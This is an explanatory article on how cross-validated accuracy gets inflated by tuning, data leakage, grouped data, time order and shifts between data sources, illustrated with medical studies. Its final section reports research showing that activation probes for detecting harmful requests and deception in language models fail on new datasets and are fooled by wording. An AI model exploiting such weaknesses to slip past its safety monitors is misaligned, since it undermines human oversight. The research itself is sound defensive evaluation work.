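Tsamardinos and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no further training. It uses the out-of-fold predictions that ordinary tuning has already produced.

1. Put the predictions in a table with one row per case and one column per configuration.
2. Draw as many rows as there are cases, with replacement. On average this leaves out about 37 per cent of the cases.
3. Find the configuration with the best score on the rows drawn.
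4. Score that configuration on the cases left out.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the results.

Each draw simulates choosing the best model on one set of cases and testing it on another. The spread of the results also gives a confidence interval. If the cross-validation was repeated, all of one person's predictions must stay together because they are not independent.

In simulations with average true accuracies of 60 per cent, the selected model's uncorrected score was up to 17 points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction underestimated accuracy, by 1.3 points more than nested cross-validation on average and by 3.4 points at worst, with only 20 cases. With ten or nearly ten folds in both loops, and the 610 configurations that Tsamardinos and colleagues tried on real data, nested cross-validation takes 61,011 training runs and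 the bootstrap method takes 6,101, including the final classifier.

An older shortcut, by Ryan and Robert Tibshirani, estimates the bias by comparing the configuration that wins overall with the best configuration in each fold. Tsamardinos and colleagues found it unreliable on small samples. With leave-one-out, each case will probably have at least one configuration that predicts it correctly, so the method can double the estimated error, for example from 70 to 140 per cent.

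### The case that the bias is often small

Some researchers think these precautions are excessive for ordinary work. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 algorithms on 115 two-class datasets. They used half of each dataset to choose the best algorithm, once by nested cross-validation and once by the ordinary cross-validation score from tuning, and tested the choices on the other half. For algorithms with few settings, the two methods chose classifiers of practically equal quality.

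This is a good reason to skip nesting when the aim is to pick an algorithm, but it doesn't justify publishing the winning score, which Wainer and Cawley themselves describe as optimistic.

There is also direct evidence that the inflation can be slight. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that searches for models automatically, compares the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that separate validation data would have picked. Averaged over 58 datasets, the difference was 0.11 percentage points with two candidates, 0.13 with ten and 0.27 with 80. A standard formula for independent scores allowed for as much as 1.30 points with 80 candidates. (Few of the searches were that long, so the last figure partly reflects shorter ones.)

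Sample size seems to matter most. When Tsamardinos and colleagues tried their 610 configurations on samples from nine real datasets, the tuned score was too high with 100 cases or fewer, but the bias nearly disappeared at 500. Smaller training sets also lower the score slightly, which can offset some of the upward bias. With 10,000 independent cases, an accuracy of 90 per cent and ten equally good configurations, luck adds less than half a percentage point, even if the scores are uncorrelated.

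The bias can be severe when many models are compared on little data. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) describes an experiment from Juha Reunanen's 2003 study of variable selection methods. A nearest-neighbour classifier of sonar signals, chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation, had a cross-validated error of 3 per cent but an error of 25 per cent on test data.

### Selection that nobody counts

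Researchers often try more configurations than they report. This commonly happens with neural networks. If a researcher tests a network on the held-out fold after each epoch and reports the best epoch, every epoch is a candidate. Software that automatically saves the best version of the network has the same effect if it monitors the held-out fold.

Suppose there are five folds of 100 cases, the true accuracy has settled at 80 per cent, and the later epochs amount to ten independent attempts. Choosing the best epoch separately in each fold gives an average score of about 86 per cent. Choosing one epoch for all five folds, by their average accuracy, gives about 83 per cent. The inflation is smaller because accuracy varies less by chance over 500 cases than over 100. The researcher can avoid this inflation by setting aside part of each training set and using it to decide when to stop training.

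Researchers can also try several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and report only the best result. If the survey of Bangladeshi shoppers had done this with its small network, it would have reported 93 per cent, but the worst run scored 79. There is also little reason to expect a lucky seed to help again when the researcher retrains on the full dataset, because the training cases have changed.

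The seed for the shuffle also affects the reported accuracy. If single repeats average 88 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 100 shuffles will reach about 92 per cent. Averaging over all the seeds, for both the network and the shuffle, removes the temptation to report only the best one.

The choices people make by hand are the hardest to count. A researcher looks at the out-of-fold errors, drops a variable that seems to cause trouble, merges two rare categories and runs everything again. Each revision may be sensible, but the researcher keeps it because the score went up. Nested cross-validation doesn't help if the outer score prompts the revision. Baygin and colleagues count any subset that has guided a decision as development data, whatever it is called. They recommend a "lockbox", a set of cases that the researcher tests on only once, after the classifier and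 its threshold are final. If the result leads to another change, the next version needs a new lockbox.

### The best fold and the missing baseline

Some papers report the accuracy of their best fold as the result, which is misleading even without any tuning. With ten folds of 100 cases each and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the best fold will score about 86 per cent by chance. The best score is higher still with smaller folds, and in leave-one-out it is 100 per cent unless the classifier gets every case wrong. The classifier from the best fold is also no better to deploy than the others, since its high score may only mean that its test cases were easy.

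An average over all folds avoids this, but it means little without an interval and a baseline. The baseline matters most when one class is rare. If 50 of 1,000 people have a disease, a rule that calls everyone healthy is right 95 per cent of the time. A classifier that finds 40 of the 50 patients and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy people is right 89.5 per cent of the time.

| | "Everyone is healthy" | Classifier |
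|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| Patients found (sensitivity) | 0% | 80% |
| Healthy people cleared (specificity) | 100% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two rates) | 50% | 85% |
| Share of flagged people who are ill (precision) | Undefined | 30% |
| Standard deviation between ten stratified folds | 0 | About 3 points |

By accuracy, the useless rule wins, and its folds agree perfectly.

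The useless rule ranks nobody above anybody else, so its AUC is only 0.5, but a high AUC can hide low precision when few people are positive. Baygin and colleagues describe a classifier with an AUC of 0.934 that correctly identifies 68 per cent of the positives and 96 per cent of the negatives. If half the population is positive, 94 per cent of its positive predictions are correct. If only 5 per cent is positive, 47 per cent of them are correct, although the AUC is the same. A paper on a rare condition therefore needs to report precision at the prevalence where people will use the classifier.

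### Averaging by fold or pooling the predictions

For plain accuracy, folds of equal size give the same figure either way. This isn't true of the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of positives found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of positives missed. George Forman and Martin Scholz examined the different ways of calculating it in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010), and found that all but one gave biased results, especially when positives were rare. The exception was to add up the counts from all the folds and apply the formula once.

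The same predictions can give very different F1 scores depending on how the folds are combined. Suppose each of ten folds contains one positive case, and the classifier finds five of the ten with no false alarms. Adding up the counts across folds gives F1 = 10 / (10 + 0 + 5) = 0.67. Averaging F1 by fold gives 0.50, because five folds score 1 and five score 0. In the five folds where the classifier flagged no cases, precision is zero divided by zero, and a program that skips those folds will report an average of 1.00.

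For the AUC, Forman and Scholz recommend the opposite, which is to average over folds. Each fold has its own fitted classifier, so pooling compares scores that may be on different scales. Suppose two folds each contain one positive and one negative. The positive scores 0.9 and the negative 0.8 in the first fold, and the positive scores 0.3 and the negative 0.2 in the second. Each fold has an AUC of 1, but pooling the four scores gives 0.75, because the positive in the second fold scores below the negative in the first.

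Baygin and colleagues generally prefer the pooled curve because they consider it more transparent. But a user of the final classifier will compare scores only from that classifier, so the average over folds is closer to what the user needs, provided each fold has enough cases of both classes. If the folds are too small for that, using fewer folds is better than pooling.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

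Two guidelines from 2024 cover much of this. TRIPOD+AI, by Gary Collins and colleagues, is a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. Under it, authors should explain how they used the data for development and evaluation, and describe every step of model building, including tuning and internal validation. They should give the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis, and report performance with confidence intervals. They should also specify their performance measures, such as how well the model separates the classes and how closely its predicted risks match the observed ones.

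REFORMS, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, is a set of 32 questions for researchers who use machine learning in any field. Researchers have to report, among other things, how they split the data, how they chose the final model and its settings, and which baselines they compared it with. They also have to justify their choice of performance measure, report its uncertainty, and explain how they kept the training and test data separate.

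Both are reporting guidelines, and neither requires nested cross-validation. A paper can satisfy every item and still report the best configuration's accuracy on the same folds used to choose it. But if it states that the researchers compared 50 configurations on 100 cases and reported the best, a reader can calculate that luck alone could have added up to about 11 percentage points to that accuracy.

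## How does leakage make every fold agree on a wrong accuracy?

Leakage happens when training uses information that would not be available when someone uses the classifier on new cases. Tuning on the test folds is one example. Most other kinds enter during data preparation, before the first shuffle, so every fold of every repeat contains the same mistake. This mistake shifts all the fold accuracies by about the same amount, and more repeats don't remove the shift.

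Leakage can also make accuracy more similar across folds. In Baygin and colleagues' constructed example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, randomly splitting the segments into ten folds gives an accuracy of 97.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points between folds. Holding out one person at a time gives 71.0 per cent, with a range of 50 to 95 per cent between people. The higher accuracy itself explains part of the difference in spread. By the binomial rule, folds of 60 segments should have a standard deviation of 5.9 points at 71 per cent accuracy and 2.2 points at 97 per cent. Anyone who chose the analysis whose folds agreed more closely would choose the one with leakage.

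*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists the usual symptoms of leakage as unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between classes. Each is easy to mistake for a sign of a good classifier.

### Choosing variables on the whole dataset

The best-known example is in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. They simulated 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 random variables unrelated to the classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50 per cent. They picked the 100 variables most strongly correlated with the classes across all 50 cases, then cross-validated a one-nearest-neighbour classifier on those 100. The cross-validated error averaged 3 per cent.

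With 5,000 random variables, some will differ between the classes by luck. In these 50 cases, the best 100 differ by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. The held-out cases show the same difference because they were also used to pick the variables, but new cases would show none. Together, the 100 differences are enough to classify nearly every held-out case correctly. Reshuffling the folds doesn't help, because every repeat uses the same 100 variables.

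Christophe Ambroise and Geoffrey McLachlan showed in 2002 that this leakage affected published research on gene activity. Some papers had reported almost no error with only a few genes, but those genes had been selected outside the cross-validation. When Ambroise and McLachlan selected the genes inside it, the error was no longer close to zero.

Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, measured the effect on DEAP, a public collection of brain recordings from people watching music videos. They tried to predict whether each person felt pleasant or unpleasant emotions. Accuracy was 77.4 per cent when they selected variables using the whole dataset and 62.2 per cent when they used only the training cases. They also attached brain-recording sensors to a watermelon and gave its recordings random labels. Selecting variables using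 the whole dataset raised accuracy on these recordings by 17 percentage points.

This kind of leakage can lead to a retraction. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) describes a prominent 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. A later reanalysis found that the paper's model had no predictive power once the selection used only training data. By then, other papers had cited the 2017 paper 254 times.

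Selecting the variables afresh in every training set prevents the leakage, even though the selected variables will differ from fold to fold. Rosenblatt and colleagues warn of a less obvious version of the mistake, in which a researcher tests the full dataset for brain networks that differ between two groups, then builds a classifier from those networks.

### Preprocessing that ignores the labels

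Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that preprocessing the data before splitting can bias the score in either direction, even when it does not use the labels. Many researchers consider such steps safe, including rescaling measurements and merging rare categories. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman allow a first screening of variables by their variance, reasoning that it gives the chosen variables no unfair advantage.

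In one of their examples, 21 cases are spread at random over 20 equally common categories, and the outcome depends only on the category. The researcher merges every category with fewer than two cases into a "rare" group and predicts the overall average for that group. All the error then comes from these categories.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the held-out case already counts towards its own category. The category is therefore rare only if none of the other 20 cases belongs to it, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. A new case was not part of the count, so its category is rare if at most one of the 21 cases belongs to it, which has a probability of 72 per cent. The cross-validated error is therefore half the true error.

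Selecting variables by their variance had the opposite effect in Moscovich and Rosset's simulations of linear regression, making the cross-validated error too high. A variable is more likely to be selected if the held-out case has an extreme value on it, and extreme values tend to produce large prediction errors. In some simulations, the error was so high that a researcher would have rejected a useful model in favour of one that always predicted zero.

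In all of Moscovich and Rosset's realistic examples, the bias disappears as the number of cases grows, if the number of variables or categories stays the same. It can be large with few cases and many variables. They also checked 20 papers published in *Science* over a year and a half that used cross-validation, and found that seven had preprocessed the whole dataset before cross-validating. They did not measure how much this changed the results.

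The correction is to learn each step from the training cases and then apply it, unchanged, to the held-out fold. For rescaling, this means

scaled value = (value − training mean) / training standard deviation

for the training and the test cases alike. It takes almost no extra computation, and common software, such as the pipelines in the Python library scikit-learn, does it automatically.

### Copies made before splitting

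When one class is rare, researchers often balance the data by copying its cases or by creating synthetic ones. A popular method called SMOTE creates each synthetic case at a point between two similar real ones. If researchers balance the data before splitting it, copies of a test case end up in the training set.

Suppose a dataset has 900 negative and 100 positive cases, and the measurements are pure noise. A researcher copies the positives until each appears nine times, which gives 900 of each class, and then runs ten-fold cross-validation with a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. Almost every positive in a test fold has an identical copy in the training set, so the classifier labels it correctly. Negatives have no copies, so the nearest neighbour of each is one of about 810 other negatives or 100 distinct positives, and the classifier labels about 89 per cent of negatives correctly.

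The average accuracy is about 94 per cent, with a standard deviation of less than two points across the ten folds. On new cases, the same classifier would correctly identify 10 per cent of the positives and 90 per cent of the negatives, which is no better than labelling 10 per cent of cases positive at random.

Gilles Vandewiele and colleagues showed in 2021 that oversampling before the split had produced overly optimistic results in research on predicting premature birth. Flipped or brightened versions of an image, like those in the bladder cancer study, can cause the same problem. Splitting first and then copying or altering only the training cases avoids it. The test fold should keep its natural mix of classes.

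### Several records from one person

Sohrab Saeb and colleagues (2017) compared two ways of cross-validating data from phones and wearable sensors. One assigned individual records to folds, and the other kept each person's records in the same fold. Splitting by record often greatly overestimated accuracy, and almost half of the clinical studies they reviewed had split their data this way.

Researchers often cut a long brain recording into short segments to get more training cases. Khan and colleagues show how much this can inflate accuracy when segments of the same recording fall in different folds. On uncut DEAP recordings, ten-fold or similar cross-validation gave an accuracy of about 53 per cent. With six segments per recording, assigned to folds at random, accuracy rose above 90 per cent, and with 60 segments it was nearly 100. When they kept all the segments of a recording in one fold,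 accuracy stayed at about 52 per cent however finely they cut the recordings. The watermelon data followed a similar pattern, although the labels were random. Segments of the same recording resemble one another and share a label, so a classifier can get the label right just by matching a segment to its recording.

Similar mistakes occur with medical images. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention that the first version of a widely read preprint on detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays had images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. The preprint's researchers corrected the mistake after a reader noticed it.

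In grouped cross-validation, the researcher assigns whole groups of cases to folds instead of single cases. The right grouping depends on the claim. Keeping each recording in one fold is enough to test a classifier on new recordings from people it has already trained on, but a claim about new people requires keeping all of each person's data in one fold. Data from paired organs, such as a person's two eyes, also belong in the same fold. If the researcher tunes the algorithm by nested cross-validation, the inner folds need the same grouping. Otherwise the tuning will favour settings that help the algorithm recognize individuals.

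Grouping makes it harder to balance the classes, because all of a person's records must stay in the same fold. Some programs balance the classes as far as whole groups allow. Grouping also requires a choice between weighting records equally and weighting people equally when people have different numbers of records. Suppose one person has 100 records, all classified correctly, and nine people have ten records each, half of them classified correctly. The accuracy is 76 per cent if every record counts equally and 55 per cent if every person does. The second figure is closer to the accuracy a new person can expect.

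Another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues has 400 eyes from 200 patients. Keeping both eyes of each patient in the same fold lowers the accuracy from 95.0 to 81.5 per cent and raises the standard deviation between folds from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points.

### Ignoring the order of time

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days of going home. With random folds, a classifier may train on patients from December and be scored on patients from the previous March. It can then benefit from changes that nobody could have known about in March, such as a new treatment or a new way of recording diagnoses. Every random fold contains a similar mix of months, so any resulting gain in accuracy is similar in every fold.

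Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that ignoring time order raised the AUC by 0.023 on average across 14 datasets with real dates. The effect was close to zero on datasets where the relation between measurements and outcome barely changed over time.

The remedy is to test only on cases that come after the training cases. The researcher can cut the timeline into six blocks, train on the first and test on the second, then train on the first two and test on the third, and so on, for five tests in total. Because the cases must stay in order, the researcher can't reshuffle them to get more repeats. The early tests also rely on small training sets.

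When outcomes take time to appear, there should also be a gap between the training and test periods. On 1 July, the hospital knows the 30-day outcome of every patient who left before June, but not of everyone who left during June. A classifier tested on patients from July onwards should therefore train only on patients who left before June.

### Measurements that stand in for the label

Some features leak the outcome because they are proxies for it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. A classifier can learn this relationship from any training set and use it in any test fold, so splitting the data correctly doesn't remove the leakage.

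Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, traced an autism-detection program's reported balanced accuracy of 0.999 to several such faults. The program combined brain scans with two questionnaires. In both questionnaire datasets, the recorded label depended only on whether the sum of ten answers reached a cut-off. A cut-off of four reproduced the labels of all 1,054 toddlers, and a cut-off of seven reproduced those of all 704 adults. The classifier had those ten answers as input, so it only had to learn to add them up and apply the cut-off.

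Without the questionnaires, the balanced accuracy fell to 0.637. Ubaida and colleagues then found that some of the predictions were random numbers drawn around the true label, and that the program had used the test site to choose the best version of its network. Correcting both faults lowered the balanced accuracy to 0.557. It rose to 0.632 after they removed the remaining leakage and switched to a better model.

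They describe the questionnaire problem as a flaw in the task's design, since the training and test cases did not overlap. The answers would also be available for a new patient. But a classifier that reproduces a questionnaire's scoring rule gives no evidence of whether a doctor would diagnose the patient. They advise checking whether the label can be calculated by hand from the measurements. Another useful check is whether each measurement would exist when the prediction is made.

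### How much each kind of leakage changes the score

Rosenblatt and colleagues compared several kinds of leakage on the same data. They predicted three things about young people from brain connectivity (how closely the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together). They ran five-fold cross-validation 100 times for each version of the analysis and measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual values. The table shows the results for one of their four datasets, which had roughly 400 to 600 participants.

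| | Attention problems | Reasoning test | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation without leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Change from selecting variables on all data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Change from repeating 20% of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Change from splitting families between folds | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Change from removing the effects of other variables on all data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

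Using the whole dataset to correct for differences between scanning sites changed the correlation by no more than 0.01. Leakage distorted the results most when the outcome was hard to predict. Age was easy to predict, and leakage barely affected its results, but using the whole dataset to select variables made a useless prediction of attention problems look respectable. The last row of the table shows that leakage can also make a real effect look smaller.

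The effect of splitting families was small partly because most participants had no relatives in the study. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used only pairs of twins from another dataset, ignoring the pairs when splitting the data raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also tested whether repetition helps. In samples of 400 people from their largest dataset, selecting variables on all the data raised the correlation for the reasoning test by 0.10 to 0.71 in single runs of cross-validation. Taking the median of ten runs narrowed that range to 0.17 to 0.67. They write that repetition mitigated the inflation, but in this case it mostly made the inflation more consistent.

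Roth tested far more datasets, 2,047 in all, from public collections. For each one, he ran the same five folds with and without a given mistake and compared the AUCs. Rescaling and similar preprocessing on the whole dataset changed the AUC by less than 0.01 on average. Selecting variables on the whole dataset also made little difference, except in 49 datasets with more than one variable for every ten cases, where it added 0.018 to the AUC. Choosing a model by its test score added 0.040.

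Duplicated cases had the largest effects, above 0.07 in the most extreme tests. The effect depended on how easily the algorithm memorizes single cases. With 10 per cent duplicates, naive Bayes gained the least and decision trees gained the most.

The typical dataset in the collection had about 1,900 cases and 18 variables, so these averages are reassuring for ordinary tables of data but don't apply to a study with 50 patients and 5,000 genes. The comparison also can't detect unrecorded relations between cases, because random folds would raise both AUCs by the same amount.

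### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. Together, these reviews identified leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the affected papers.

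The total is a minimum and can't be turned into a rate, because the reviews were not a random sample of science and some reported only the papers with errors. The list also uses a broad definition of leakage, which includes having no separate test data.

Reviews of a single topic better show how common the problem can be. Khan and colleagues read 101 papers on recognizing emotions from the DEAP recordings, and judged that 88 contained at least one of four errors. In 58 papers, segments of the same recording appeared to be in both the training and test data. Of the 37 that reduced the number of variables, only two clearly did so using the training data alone. These judgements rest on the papers' descriptions of their methods, so the review may have missed some errors or counted some that weren't made.

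Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars, where complex methods such as random forests seemed far better than logistic regression. They found 12 papers with complete code and data. Four of them claimed a large advantage for the complex methods, and those were the four that contained errors. Some had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, or reused data prepared that way, and one had used stand-ins for the outcome. (Filling in missing values is especially risky if the method uses the outcome to guess them, because the guess then carries the label.)

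After correction, the complex methods were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leakage had affected both kinds of model, but it had inflated the complex models' performance more. Leakage can therefore change which method appears best, as well as how good it looks.

### Keeping leakage out

Most of the remedies above follow from one working rule, which is to learn every data-dependent step inside the training folds and keep related records in the same fold. In practice:

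1. Decide what will be new when someone uses the classifier, such as a new person or a later month.
2. Build the folds from whole units of that kind, in time order if the claim is about the future.
3. In each training set, learn the scaling and the values that replace missing data, select the variables, add any copies of rare cases, and train the classifier.
4. Apply the fitted steps to the held-out fold without changing them, and leave out the copying.
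5. Start again from the raw data for the next fold.

Szpakowicz, Lesiński and colleagues (2026) followed much of this rule in *Proteomic machine-learning signatures associated with carotid plaque*. They looked for deposits in the neck arteries using 460 blood protein measurements from 693 people, and ran five-fold cross-validation ten times. They filled in missing values, rescaled the data and selected the proteins afresh in every training set. But they then chose a shorter list of proteins using a separate ranking, which they say was based on subsamples of the entire dataset. Unless they repeated that ranking inside each training set, the cross-validated score for the shorter list may be too high.

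The rule works only if the researcher controls the data from the start. Moscovich and Rosset point out that data have often been preprocessed in several stages before the researcher receives them. Relations between cases may also be missing from the records. Two of the four datasets that Rosenblatt and colleagues used had no family information, so nobody could have kept relatives together.

The rule also doesn't catch a measurement that stands in for the label. Finding one requires knowing how the data were produced. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose a 21-question form on which researchers must explain, among other things, why each measurement is legitimate. They acknowledge that readers can't check the answers without the code and data.

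The choice of cases can also make the task too easy before the data are split. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study on diagnosing autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Without those cases in the dataset, cross-validation could not measure how often the classifier would get them wrong, however the folds were arranged.

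## Does a cross-validated accuracy hold for data from other sources?

Even without leakage, cross-validation tests a classifier only on cases like those in the dataset, because every fold is drawn at random from the same collection. The score applies to future cases only if they come from the same population and are measured and labelled in the same way. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) warn that this is unlikely to be true of patients from a hospital that contributed no data.

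### What can change between sources

Let x stand for a case's measurements and y for its class. The population behind a dataset has a joint distribution

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) is how common each set of measurements is, and P(y | x) is how likely each class is among cases with those measurements.

If P(x) changes, the classifier is applied to a different mix of cases. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours in which the average age of patients ranged from 43 to 56 across the nine largest centres. A new mix can lower the AUC even if the classifier works as well as before for each type of patient, because similar patients are harder to rank. When researchers tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on new data, the median AUC was 0.64, against 0.76 in the original data. Adjusting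 for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall probably came from the new patients being more alike.

The class frequencies, P(y), can change too. In the ovarian study, 26 per cent of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. Precision falls as the positive class becomes rarer. If a classifier flagged 90 per cent of malignant tumours and cleared 90 per cent of benign ones, 76 per cent of the tumours it flagged at the cancer centres would be malignant, but only half of those it flagged elsewhere would be.

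Finally, the relation between measurements and class, P(y | x), can change. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001, its average estimate was 5.6 per cent and actual mortality was 4.1 per cent. By 2011 the average estimate had risen to 7.6 per cent but mortality had fallen to 2.8 per cent, so patients with the same measurements had become less likely to die. The AUC showed no steady decline over the period, so EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well, but its risk estimates had become much too high.

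A classifier can also do worse on other patients from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to recognize COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set, collected there over a partly overlapping period that ended 11 months later.

Random folds hide all of these changes, just as they hid the differences between the four types of RNA site.

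### The postoperative ileus study

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the abdomen*, tried to predict postoperative ileus, in which the bowel stops moving normally after an operation. They studied 2,000 patients who had non-abdominal surgery at two hospitals. They split the first hospital's patients at random into a training cohort and an internal testing cohort, and used the second hospital's patients for external validation (testing a finished classifier on data from another source, place or period). They narrowed 38 candidate variables to seven, compared eight algorithms and chose a random forest.

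To check its stability, they ran five-fold cross-validation and drew one ROC curve per fold for each cohort. They describe the curves as "tightly clustered with minimal variance".

| Cohort | Patients with ileus | AUC in the abstract | Mean AUC over five folds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 162 of 1,050 | 0.942 | 0.863 (0.832–0.895) |
| Internal testing | 76 of 450 | 0.917 | 0.848 (0.816–0.881) |
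| External | 71 of 500 | 0.895 | 0.782 (0.745–0.820) |

They concluded that the model had "strong generalization capabilities" and no significant overfitting or sampling bias. The curves don't support that conclusion. The folds agreed closely in every cohort, yet the mean AUC was 6.6 points lower at the second hospital than in the internal test. Someone who saw only the first hospital's curves would have had no warning of this drop.

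Chen and colleagues also don't explain how they used the external folds. If they had divided the external patients into fifths and scored the finished forest on each, the mean would have been close to 0.895. The figure of 0.782 makes more sense if they retrained the forest on four fifths of the external patients each time. But then it measures the performance of a model built at the second hospital and doesn't show how well the first hospital's model works on patients from elsewhere.

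It is also uncertain whether the drop is real. A standard formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.85 for the AUC of a fixed classifier that scores 0.782 on 71 patients with ileus and 429 without. That is much wider than the interval in the table. When the formula is applied to both cohorts, the interval for the change at the second hospital runs from a gain of two points to a drop of 15.

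The second hospital may have been a weak test. The three cohorts did not differ significantly on any of the 39 characteristics compared, whereas Van Calster and colleagues write that notable differences between centres are the rule. According to the results section, all 2,000 patients were "randomly allocated" to the three cohorts. This contradicts the methods section, and if it were true, there would be no external cohort.

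A more cautious paper, *External validation of predictive models for prolonged postoperative ileus following colorectal resection*, tested existing models on patients from one centre, 43 of whom had prolonged ileus. It describes its estimates as imprecise and claims only a "single-centre transportability assessment".

### When a classifier recognizes the hospital

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the data at hand for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The best-documented medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana.

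A neural network trained on combined images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, but only 0.815 (95 per cent interval 0.745 to 0.885) on images from Indiana.

In the pooled data, a model could have scored well by recognising where each image came from. About 91 per cent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80 per cent of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking the images only by source, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could tell the two sources apart, since one trained to identify the hospital system was right on more than 99.9 per cent of test images from each.

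Zech and colleagues also tested the pneumonia network on one hospital system at a time, so that identifying the hospital no longer helped. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, and its result in Indiana was no worse. The pooled test overstating the network's performance therefore explains the gap between the pooled and Indiana results more than any failure in Indiana does.

They tested this explanation with training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When one hospital had about ten times the other's rate, the AUC on pooled data from the same hospitals was higher than with equal rates, but the AUC in Indiana was not. Because random folds mix data from the same hospitals, every repeat of cross-validation would have included the gain from the shortcut.

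The evidence is limited because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and because networks trained on a single hospital system did not do significantly worse on the Indiana images than on images from that system.

Matching can also reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. When its developers compared fractures with non-fractures in patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC was 0.67. When they also matched on factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, the AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

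### Probes that detect harmful requests and deception

The same thing happens in research on language models. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether a request is harmful or the model is being deceptive.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, some harmless and some meant to extract dangerous help or hijack the model. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. On three other models, the AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

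Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to get the label right. A classifier trained to name the dataset was correct 96.6 per cent of the time. But this isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on datasets that mixed both classes. On one of them it was 94.5 per cent when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same dataset and 69.1 per cent when it hadn't. (Some of the fall in AUC may also come from pooling the scores of 17 different probes, which need not share a scale.)

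The drop can be far larger when a probe is trained on only two datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models, each time using one set of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out requests from the same sets, but between 0 and 43 per cent on two new sets of harmful requests, which means the probes classified most of those requests as harmless.

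Wang and colleagues traced this to wording. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. The researchers also made harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still labelled most of these as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent.

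Accuracy at a fixed threshold can exaggerate the problem, since a probe may rank new requests sensibly even when the threshold is wrong for them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) confirms that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

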